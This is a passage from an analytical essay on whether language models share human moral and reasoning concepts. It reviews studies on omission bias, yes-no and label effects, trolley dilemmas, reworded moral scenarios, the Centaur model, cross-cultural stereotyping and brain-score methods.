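If a model correctly answers five problems on which most people commit a fallacy, whether this counts against humanlike concepts depends on what causes the fallacy. Suppose a system with human concepts errs 60 percent of the time and a system with different concepts errs 5 percent of the time. Five right answers then lower the probability of human concepts from one half to about 1 percent. But if careful checking prevents the error regardless of the system's concepts, right answers are equally likely either way and the probability stays at one half.

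The second assumption is more plausible for logical fallacies. Lampinen and colleagues found that people who took longer on the card task were more accurate, and they presumably didn't acquire new concepts in those extra seconds. The erotetic theory also implies that someone who reasons in the human way can avoid the fallacy by asking more questions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that having Qwen3-14B write out its reasoning before answering cut the effect of content on accuracy from 21 percentage points to about 1. Yet the model's internal patterns for "valid" and "true" remained similar, so it still had the mixture of concepts that seems to cause the error.

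When a model stops making human errors, researchers lose some evidence that its concepts are human, but the change isn't evidence that they are alien. They also can't rely on the errors of an earlier, weaker model, because further training may have changed the model's concepts as well as its accuracy. They would need new problems that both people and the new model get wrong. The original ARC puzzles are too easy for the most capable models, which already score close to 100 percent on them.

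## Omission bias and other distortions in moral judgment

We need a standard to call a moral judgment an error, and people disagree about what that standard should be. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but no similar check can show whether someone was wrong to let a stranger drown.

Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children and the vaccine against it kills 5. Some parents would still refuse the vaccine because they could not bear to have caused their child's death. This is omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will call the refusal an error, but someone who holds that doing harm is worse than allowing it may think the parents are right.

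The disagreement over whether these judgments are mistakes matters less for the argument from shared errors than it seems to, because a system without human concepts may be as unlikely to reproduce people's contested answers as their wrong ones. It matters more for value learning, because a system that learns from people should keep their values but may need to correct their mistakes.

Inconsistency is a less disputed kind of error. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Anyone who answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" has contradicted themselves, whatever moral theory they hold.

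### People and chatbots on the same dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies that looked for both kinds of error. In Study 1, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people on these. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, as in a decision about medically assisted suicide. On these, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did.

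Classic dilemmas can't isolate a preference for inaction. As *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains, saving more people in these dilemmas usually requires action, so a person who refuses may be following a moral rule or just be reluctant to act. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models in Study 1 favored inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. Obedience to rules therefore doesn't explain their preference.

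Study 2, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also included logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

Study 3 had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. The models showed both biases again. 404 Media reports an average gap of 4.6 percentage points between people's "yes" and "no" answers, compared with gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

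Part of that gap may exist because the models were more lenient than people, which is a real difference but not an inconsistency. According to 404 Media, the questions were whether someone would be in the wrong for doing something and whether they would be in the wrong for not doing it. Someone can consistently answer "no" to both, because sometimes either choice is fine.

The word "amplified" in the paper's title doesn't quite fit the results on altruism. On questions such as one about a job that you hate but that helps many people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do anything. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't. On these questions, then, there was no human bias for the models to amplify. Dolan similarly reports that people showed neither bias in the Reddit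 dilemmas.

### Fine-tuning as the source

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, one was then fine-tuned (trained further) to be a chatbot, and one, Centaur, was fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

This result counts against the simplest copying account, in which the chatbot picked up the bias from human writing. Human writing often expresses reluctance to cause harm, but the text predictor didn't show the bias even though it was trained on as much of that writing as the chatbot was. Centaur was trained directly on human choices and didn't show the bias either.

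Copying could still happen during fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer cautious advice even if they would act less cautiously themselves. A chatbot could learn from these ratings that it is safer not to recommend anything drastic. It could follow that policy about giving advice without distinguishing harm that someone does from harm that someone allows.

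The comparison covers a single family of models, and text predictors often answer questions erratically. A model whose answers are close to random will show little bias of any kind, so the text predictor's result would be stronger evidence if its answers were otherwise consistent. This concern applies less to Centaur, which was trained to answer as people do.

### Balanced presentation

Omission bias and a preference for the word "no" are easy to confuse, because declining to act often means answering "no". The test of omission bias in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem. In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is either waiting for your word or about to go ahead unless you stop them. The question is whether you will have the friend do it in the first case, and whether you will stop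 the friend in the second. A model that answers "no" both times has declined to act both times, although the deer lives on in the first case and dies in the second.

A model that answers "no" to everything would get the same result. Balanced presentation removes the ambiguity by adding a version of each question in which "yes" means not acting. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer.

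| Question | Always says "no" | Never acts | Wants the deer killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waiting: will you tell them to go ahead? | No | No | Yes |
| Friend waiting: will you leave the deer alone? | No | Yes | No |
| Friend about to act: will you stop them? | No | No | No |
| Friend about to act: will you let them carry on? | No | Yes | Yes |

Lee and colleagues' test has questions like those in the first and third rows, which don't distinguish the first two respondents. Across all four rows, each respondent has a different pattern. A researcher would also put "yes" before "no" in half the questions and after it in the other half, in case the order affects the answers.

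The test has 218 scenarios and covers eight models. The share of scenarios in which a model said "no" both times ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. The share was lower in the larger model of each family compared, falling from 49 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 11 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.0 Flash also said "yes" both times in 23 percent of scenarios, more often than any other model, so its low share of double "no" answers doesn't simply mean it was more consistent than the others.

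These rates depend on the choice of scenarios. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each one from five philosophical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept those on which the standpoints firmly disagreed. Double "no" answers averaged about 30 percent in the scenarios they kept and 12 percent in the ones they dropped. No people answered the questions, so we can't tell from these rates whether the models' bias is larger than people's.

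Saying "no" both times isn't always a mistake, since someone who thinks we are more responsible for what we do than for what we let happen could sincerely give both answers. That defense is weaker in another of Lee and colleagues' examples, where a model advises a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled but not to arrange the same surgery if it isn't. The patient's condition is the same in both cases, and few moral theories would make the right choice depend on whether the surgery is already scheduled. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better.

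### The word, its position and the verdict

When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting what the question proposes, favoring the word "no", or favoring whichever answer comes last in "yes or no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these explanations using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Huang collected 1.35 million answers from ten newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run with different amounts of reasoning.

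Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let $d$ be the difference between how often a model endorses the course when endorsing it takes a "yes" and how often it does so when endorsing it takes a "no". A consistent model has a $d$ of zero, and one that leans towards "no" has a negative $d$. Huang measured $d$ with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. A pull towards the word stays the same when the order changes, while a pull towards a position changes sign, so averaging separates them:

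$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2} \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, had the largest bias in the study. With "yes" printed first, its $d$ was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. The formulas imply a $d$ of about −0.49 with "no" printed first.

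To test whether the models preferred one verdict over the other, Huang replaced the words "yes" and "no" with letters, so that A meant "yes" in some questions and "no" in others. Sonnet 4.5 then had no detectable preference for approving or rejecting. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. The apparent disapproval was a measurement artifact caused by the printed answers. Most of the effect also disappeared when Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering.

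Some of the newest models had the opposite problem. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had a $d$ near zero and would have passed a simple test for yes-no bias. But when letters replaced the words, it had a preference of +0.42 for the *affirmative* verdict, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This effect also depended on the wording. Huang had switched only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". With fully rewritten questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

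One possible objection is that approving and opposing aren't true opposites, since a neutral person could say "no" to both. Huang's best reply is that two models were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but only one of them had a strong bias toward "no", and neutrality alone would have produced that bias in both.

Huang's results make the yes-no bias much weaker evidence about moral judgment. They don't show what caused the bias in the older models that Cheung and colleagues tested, since Huang tested none of them. They also have little bearing on the omission bias, because Huang didn't design the study to separate acting from not acting.

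The models had fairly stable opinions despite the format effects. Huang asked them to state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the responses. About 97.5 percent of the responses clearly chose a course of action, and two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses both scored. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. A study that only collects yes-or-no answers could easily miss how much a model and a person agree.

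### Option labels

The labels on answer options can make a model appear to have a moral preference, even when the options aren't "yes" and "no". The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave several models similar choices, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and found that they broadly shared human preferences for sparing humans over pets and more people over fewer.

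In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) first reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Then they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's preferences reversed, and it chose "(B)" in almost every usable answer. When they kept the original labels but listed "Case 2" first, it strongly favored "Case 1", whatever that case contained.

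A model's preference for a label can look like a preference for a group of people because Takemoto's scenarios weren't balanced. Suppose "Case 1" spares the younger group in 60 scenarios out of 100. A model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to favor the young by 60 to 40. If the labels are swapped, the same model will seem to favor the old. If each label spared the younger group in 50 scenarios, the model would correctly show no preference for either group.

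When Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios to be balanced, some models chose at random on several of the characteristics. Small changes to the prompt could shift preferences in every model they tested. Yet in scenarios where no values conflicted, the models were accurate, even under rewording. Labels seem to matter most when a model has no strong preference between the options.

To make a comparison fair, researchers often give models exactly the questions that people answered, as *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* did with ChatGPT and Claude. Even with identical wording, the comparison will be off if the order of the options affects the model and people differently, unless the researchers vary the order for both.

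### Blaming the driverless car

People and models match more closely when judging who is to blame for a crash. People tend to judge a machine more harshly than a human driver for the same harm. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do too. They began with an earlier experiment in which 325 Chinese participants read a news report about a fatal crash in a car that could be driven by a person or an automated system. In one version the person caused the crash, and in the other the system did. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 1 to 10. Chu and colleagues ran each version in about 90 separate chats with each model.

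| | Machine | Human driver | Gap | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, people | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Blame, GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Responsibility, people | 7.90 | 7.22 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Responsibility, GPT-4 | 9.73 | 9.32 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 shared the human bias, but GPT-3.5 did not. Whether GPT-4 exaggerated it depends on the measure. Cohen's *d* divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the answers, and by this measure GPT-4's bias was two to four times as large as people's. Much of that difference arises because GPT-4's ratings varied less. Its blame ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, compared with around 1.8 for people. In rating points, GPT-4's bias was somewhat larger than people's for blame and smaller for responsibility, where its ratings were already close to the maximum of 10.

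The two spreads also measure different things. The human spread reflects differences of opinion among 325 people, while GPT-4's comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly. One person asked about the crash many times would presumably give similar answers too.

In a second study, Chu and colleagues used American scenarios in which the crash was bad luck, such as a tree falling in front of the car. GPT-4 again judged the machine more harshly, but GPT-3.5 did not do so consistently. For a third study, they wrote a new crash scenario that was unlikely to be in the models' training text and gave it to both the models and people. This time both models and the people judged the machine more harshly.

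Because the scenario was new, the models are unlikely to have recalled answers to that particular question. They may still have copied a general attitude, since people have written a lot about the dangers of driverless cars. Chu and colleagues also suggest that the models' judgments may have different causes from people's. Earlier research attributed people's harsher judgments partly to stronger negative feelings about crashes caused by machines. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings when asked how negative the machine-caused crash made it feel, but such a rating is poor evidence that a feeling produced its judgment.

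Harsher blame may not be an error. It could reflect reasonable caution about a new technology, or a fair expectation that machines should drive better than people. In the first experiment, the questions about the machine referred to "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", so participants were judging a company as well as a car. Many people would hold a company that sells a faulty product to a higher standard than a driver who made a mistake.

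### The lever and the footbridge

People are also more willing to sacrifice one person to save five if they can do it impersonally, for example by diverting a runaway trolley with a switch rather than pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave a standard set of such dilemmas to 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. The people and both models approved more readily of the impersonal sacrifices. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for the older version and 12.11 for the newer one.

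A *d* of 12 is far outside the range normally seen in psychology, and it mostly reflects how little the newer model's answers varied. The dilemmas also come from well-known papers from the early 2000s, so the models may well have been trained on them, along with long discussions of why pushing the man seems worse. Copying is therefore a more plausible explanation here than for Chu and colleagues' new crash scenario.

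Later models show the same contrast, though it depends on the prompt. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked for advice on both cases 1,000 times. GPT-4o said to pull the lever 41.5 percent of the time and never said to push the man. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, said to pull the lever 99.2 percent of the time and to push the man 40.1 percent of the time.

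Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment and varied the prompt. With the original wording, GPT-4o said to pull the lever 30 percent of the time on March 5 and 14 percent nine days later, although the model's version number hadn't changed. Many of its other answers were refusals or evasions. It endorsed pulling the lever 100 percent of the time when the prompt described the situation instead of just naming the trolley problem, and 99 percent of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". It still never endorsed pushing the man.

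Himmelreich treats these prompts as equivalent. That is fair for the fuller description but doubtful for "morally permissible", because an act can be permissible without being something you should do. GPT-4o-mini seems to have responded to that difference, or at least to the wording. It called pushing the man permissible 92 percent of the time but almost never said the user should do it. It also answered "yes" to the lever question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers on the lever may not reflect a moral view.

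When given a full description, GPT-4o went from 100 percent in one case to zero in the other. It distinguishes the two cases as people do, but its answers didn't vary within either case, while people disagree about both. As with omission bias, not everyone would call the distinction a mistake. Someone who believes it is wrong to use a person as a tool has a reason to treat the footbridge differently.

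### Direction, size and cause

A bias can go in only two directions, so a biased model whose concepts differ from human ones will still match the human direction about half the time by chance. Even if humanlike concepts guaranteed a match, finding one would only double the odds that the model has such concepts. Omission bias is weaker evidence still, because a chatbot trained to be cautious would lean towards inaction whatever its concepts were. If such training produces the human direction 90 percent of the time, a match raises the odds by only about a tenth.

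Size could be more informative, since far fewer explanations would predict a bias as large as the human one and no larger. Models often overshoot, however, and an exaggerated bias has at least two very different explanations. One is that the model has the same bias as people but commits itself more firmly. Huang's formula for how a model's opinion turns into a yes-or-no answer shows how this can happen:

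$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is how far the model leans toward approving the action, $m$ is how far the wording shifts that leaning, added for one wording and subtracted for the other, and $s$ is how gradually the answers change as the leaning does. For example, two respondents might both lean neither way ($\theta = 0$) and be shifted equally by the wording ($m = 0.1$). The one with $s = 0.5$ approves 55 percent of the time under one wording and 45 percent under the other, a gap of 10 points. The one with $s = 0.05$ approves 88 and 12 percent of the time, a gap of 76 points. The second respondent looks more than seven times as biased because its answers are more decisive, even though the bias is the same.

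Huang's estimates of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, so differences this large do occur between models. Huang did not estimate $s$ for people. The formula also explains why a bias can vanish without the model becoming less susceptible to it. With $\theta = 0.5$, the decisive respondent would clearly favor the action and answer "yes" to both wordings almost every time.

The other explanation is that the model's bias is unrelated to the human one, though both favor inaction. A chatbot that has learned to avoid recommending anything drastic would strongly prefer inaction even without the concept that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The gap of nearly 50 points on questions where people showed no bias fits this explanation better, since firmer commitment can't amplify a bias of zero. The finding that the bias appeared only in the fine-tuned chatbot also fits it better.

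The two kinds of model would extend human judgments to new cases differently. A model that shared the human distinction between doing and allowing harm, but answered too firmly, might give reasonable advice if asked for a rating instead of a yes or no. A model that had only learned caution might advise against any dramatic step, including a rescue nearly everyone would approve of. Researchers could tell them apart by changing who causes the harm while keeping the default, the answer words and their order the same. This should change the first model's answers, as it does people's, but not the second's.

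## Moral scenarios with a few words changed

Small changes to a scenario can also show whether a model's moral ratings depend on what happened or on the words that describe it. The ratings can be very close to people's. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 short descriptions of 464 good and bad acts, such as shouting at a waiter, taking another driver's parking space and pulling a person out of the path of a car. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average ratings people had given the same acts in earlier studies.

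Agreement on such familiar acts is weak evidence of shared concepts. Dillion and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3.5 had memorized the scenarios. One check, described in *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, examined how the model completed the scenarios' opening words. But a model that has never seen a particular sentence about stealing a parking space has still read many complaints about people who do it. It could repeat the usual verdict without understanding what makes the act wrong, as the copying account would predict.

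Dillion and colleagues were also cautious, calling their result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be especially easy to predict because they depend heavily on whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 matched people's judgments less closely when moral considerations conflicted. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than they did.

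### From "shame" to "shave"

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the scenarios and changed the meaning of each while keeping most of its words. In one, they changed a single letter, so that a person cut off a local elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets.

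| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves → food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
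| Helped a man in a wheelchair cross → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

People's average rating crossed zero in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's crossed zero in none. The next table gives each model's correlation with people on the two sets and the average distance its ratings moved. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Average change |
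|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The models needed only to tell good acts from bad ones to correlate this highly with people on the original scenarios. People's average ratings of these 30 acts were all either at most −1.96 or at least 2.40. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the models made any finer distinctions.

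The correlations for the reworded scenarios are also less impressive than they seem. If each model had ignored the changes and repeated its original ratings, its correlation with people's new ratings would have been between 0.51 and 0.56. With their actual ratings of the new versions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better than that, and Llama and Centaur did only slightly better.

Schröder and colleagues attribute the results to how models generalize. They argue that training on text gives us reason to expect a model to respond similarly to similar strings of words, but not to similar meanings. They also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible method can use observations of people alone to find a model that responds like them to every possible input. The proof implies that failures exist, but it doesn't establish whether they are common or involve moral judgments.

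The strong form of this explanation, that models respond only to the words, doesn't fit all the data. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved 2.4 points towards neutral when the traps were for rats instead of cats, and Llama's ratings moved more than twice as far as GPT-4o-mini's on average. Both models responded to some of the changes in meaning, but to far fewer than people did.

People may also have overlooked some changes. Their average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection was 1.76, which is hard to explain unless many of them read it as helping him across. If so, people and GPT-4o-mini made the same error on this scenario, perhaps in both cases because the familiar version is so predictable.

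### Training a model on human choices

Centaur is a model built to predict human behavior, including mistakes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The training rewarded the model for predicting what each person did, so if a participant in a gambling task picked the worse slot machine, for example, the model had to predict that choice. The experiments also included moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

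Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. It typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for the original Llama and 57 percent for psychologists' specialized models. It beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in experiments outside its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a two-option gambling task, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the training data had left out. In a further test, Centaur predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. It was right 64 percent of the time about people and 35 percent about the agent. The people in the original study were also worse at predicting the agent, so Centaur reproduced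 a human error without the researchers aiming for it.

Critics doubt that good predictions show humanlike thinking. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that the model may rely on a shortcut. For example, in the main tests Centaur could see each person's earlier choices, and someone who keeps pressing the same key is easy to predict without understanding the task. Binz and colleagues partly addressed this by having Centaur play three of the games itself, responding to its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one game, it explored about as much as people do and earned about the same reward.

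Jeffery Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Neuroscience News reported another critique, that the main obstacle is the model's failure to respond to the intent behind language, not a shortage of data.

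The reworded scenarios support that last criticism. Centaur closely fit people's behavior in 160 experiments, but it did not judge these new cases as people do. Its results were almost the same as those of Llama, the model it was fine-tuned from, so training on millions of human choices had not made it better at detecting when a changed word changes the morality of an act. The fine-tuning data may have contained too few examples of this kind, since much of it came from tasks such as gambling and memory games.

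### Were the reworded scenarios fair?

Some of the reworded scenarios are very odd. In one, a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another, someone closed the elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. Chatbots often get messages with mistakes, and answering what the writer meant is usually helpful, so GPT-4o-mini may have rated the first scenario as an ordinary rescue of a kitten from a tree.

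Schröder and colleagues anticipated that surprising words might be read as misprints, so they told both people and models that the words were not errors and that they should assume the events had happened. Misprints also can't explain every failure, because nobody would take "food for their children" for a typing error. Researchers could separate the explanations by asking a model to restate each scenario before rating it. If the model restated "rightfully convicted" as "wrongfully convicted", it would have misread the sentence. If it restated the sentence correctly and still approved of the campaign, its moral judgment would differ from most people's.

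In June 2026, Dillion, Liu and colleagues defended the models in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. Dillion had also led the 2023 study. People in the new study rated how confusing the scenarios were, giving Schröder and colleagues' reworded versions an average of 2.70 and the originals 1.45. If people used the same seven-point scale as the models, 2.70 is still much nearer to "perfectly clear" than to "extremely confusing".

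Dillion and colleagues also wrote 72 versions of their own, which people found less confusing (1.58). On these, four models correlated with people at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. GPT-5, the newest of the four, reached 0.95.

These new versions test somewhat different things. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning while keeping the wording nearly identical, so a model that relies on the words will give the wrong answer. Cue-conflict images work in a similar way, by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Dillion and colleagues changed features such as the harm done and the victim's vulnerability, but didn't try to keep the wording nearly identical. If the words change along with the meaning, a model can do well by relying on either. The high correlations show that the models can handle new scenarios, which is evidence against simple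 memorization, but not that they would respond to a change in one decisive word.

The 2026 study also reexamined the scenarios that Schröder and colleagues had reworded. The models' ratings were 1.08 points further from people's on the reworded versions than on the originals. After adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario, this difference fell to 0.63 points. After also adjusting for how much people disagreed, it was 0.44 points and no longer statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues conclude that unstable human judgments probably explain much of the models' poor performance.

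That conclusion seems too strong to me. With only 30 pairs, the remaining gap could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to the full 1.08 points. Adjusting for disagreement may also remove part of the failure that the test was meant to detect. On a scale that ends at 4, an average rating of 3 leaves much less room for disagreement than an average near zero. Disagreement is therefore partly a sign that the average rating is moderate, and a model that gives only extreme ratings will be furthest off on those scenarios. In the 2025 data, GPT-4o-mini rated none of the reworded acts within 1.5 points of zero, while people's average was within one point of zero for eleven of them.

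People's ratings varied more for the reworded scenarios, with a typical standard deviation of about 2.2 points, up from 1.6 for the originals. But about 187 people rated each version, so the averages are still reliable, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. It is less clear what the averages mean. An average near zero could come from people who agree that shaving someone is morally neutral, from people who disagree, or from a mixture of those who noticed the new word and those who didn't.

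The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The four that Schröder and colleagues tested were already well behind the best available. The 2026 study included GPT-5 but pooled its models when it analyzed the disputed scenarios, so its main comparison doesn't show how GPT-5 alone did on them. GPT-5 was much better than the older models at predicting which scenarios would confuse people (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5), which suggests it would detect more of the changes. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with models released in 2026, and a model that reasons before it answers might well pass.

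### Whose judgments the models match

The human ratings in both rewording studies came from people in the United States. Whalen notes in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that the data behind Centaur came mainly from educated people in industrialized Western countries. A model that matches these groups may not match other people.

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Aliah Zewail and colleagues tested how accurately models estimate the moral views of different populations. They used a survey in which 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements about six values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each country would answer.

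The models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia cared about these values, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Asking in local languages didn't remove the underestimation. The researchers also found the same pattern with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The main survey was online, so its participants may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries.

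These errors concern a model's knowledge of people, which is separate from its own moral concepts. An American has human concepts and might also guess badly about people in Morocco. But value learning needs both the knowledge and the concepts, because a system with an accurate concept of loyalty could still serve people badly if it underestimates how much they care about loyalty.

The pattern varies by model and topic. In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues also had two models estimate average answers to 36 survey questions about family life in 32 countries. The survey data came out after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have copied them. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States and least accurate for Japan. Llama 3.3 70B also did poorly on Japan but was most accurate for India and South Africa.

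People misjudge other groups' values too. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's coauthors, told Dolan that American liberals and conservatives misread each other in predictable ways, and that AI systems can reproduce distorted views that people already hold. The models' stereotypes may therefore be errors that people share, but the study didn't test this. It compared the models with what people in each country said about themselves, not with foreigners' guesses. If a model has learned these stereotypes from Western writing, resembling Western writers makes it worse at learning what everyone else values.

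## Predicting brain activity from language models

People and models can give the same answer for different reasons, as the soup questions suggested. Researchers can look for the cause of a model's answer by switching off some of its attention heads. They can't do the same to parts of a person's brain, but they can record brain activity. If a model's activations track a person's brain activity while both process the same text, the model and the person may represent the text in similar ways. A mistake they share would then be more likely to have the same cause.

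### How to calculate a brain score

A brain score measures how well a model's internal activations predict recorded brain activity. Researchers usually obtain it with an encoding model, a statistical model that translates activations into brain responses:

1. People read or listen to a text while a scanner records their brain activity. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels.
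2. The researchers feed the same text to a language model and save the activations of one layer.
3. For each voxel, they fit a linear map, a set of weights that turns the activations into a predicted response.
4. They use these weights to predict the voxel's responses to text they left out of step 3, and correlate the predictions with the actual responses.
5. They divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach with such noisy recordings.

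The usual technique for step 3 is ridge regression. If $X$ holds the activations and $y_v$ holds the responses of voxel $v$, it chooses the weights $\beta_v$ that minimize

$$\lVert y_v - X\beta_v \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta_v \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 activations, while one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression without a penalty can fit the training data perfectly, including its noise.

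*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a typical result. For English speakers listening to a story, predictions from Meta's LLaMA-2-7B had an average correlation of 0.213 with the recordings. Dividing by the noise ceiling of 0.251 gives a score of 0.85. A correlation of 0.213 means the predictions account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the recordings, even though the score is high.

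A high score shows that the activations contain information that helps predict the voxels. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to produce an answer, because the weights come from the regression, not from the model.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with a brain without fitting a map between them. Suppose people see pictures of a wolf, a dog and a spoon. For each pair of pictures, researchers calculate how much the brain's responses differ and how much the model's activations differ. This gives two tables of differences, and the score is the correlation between them. The score is high if the brain and the model both respond similarly to the wolf and the dog but differently to the spoon.

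*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows with simulations that two systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways can still get a high score if the images contain the right confound. For example, if every animal stands on grass and every tool lies on a white table, a system that sorts by background will produce much the same table of differences as one that sorts animals from tools. The paper argues that the image sets in current use probably contain such confounds.

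### The 2021 result and a model that knew no words

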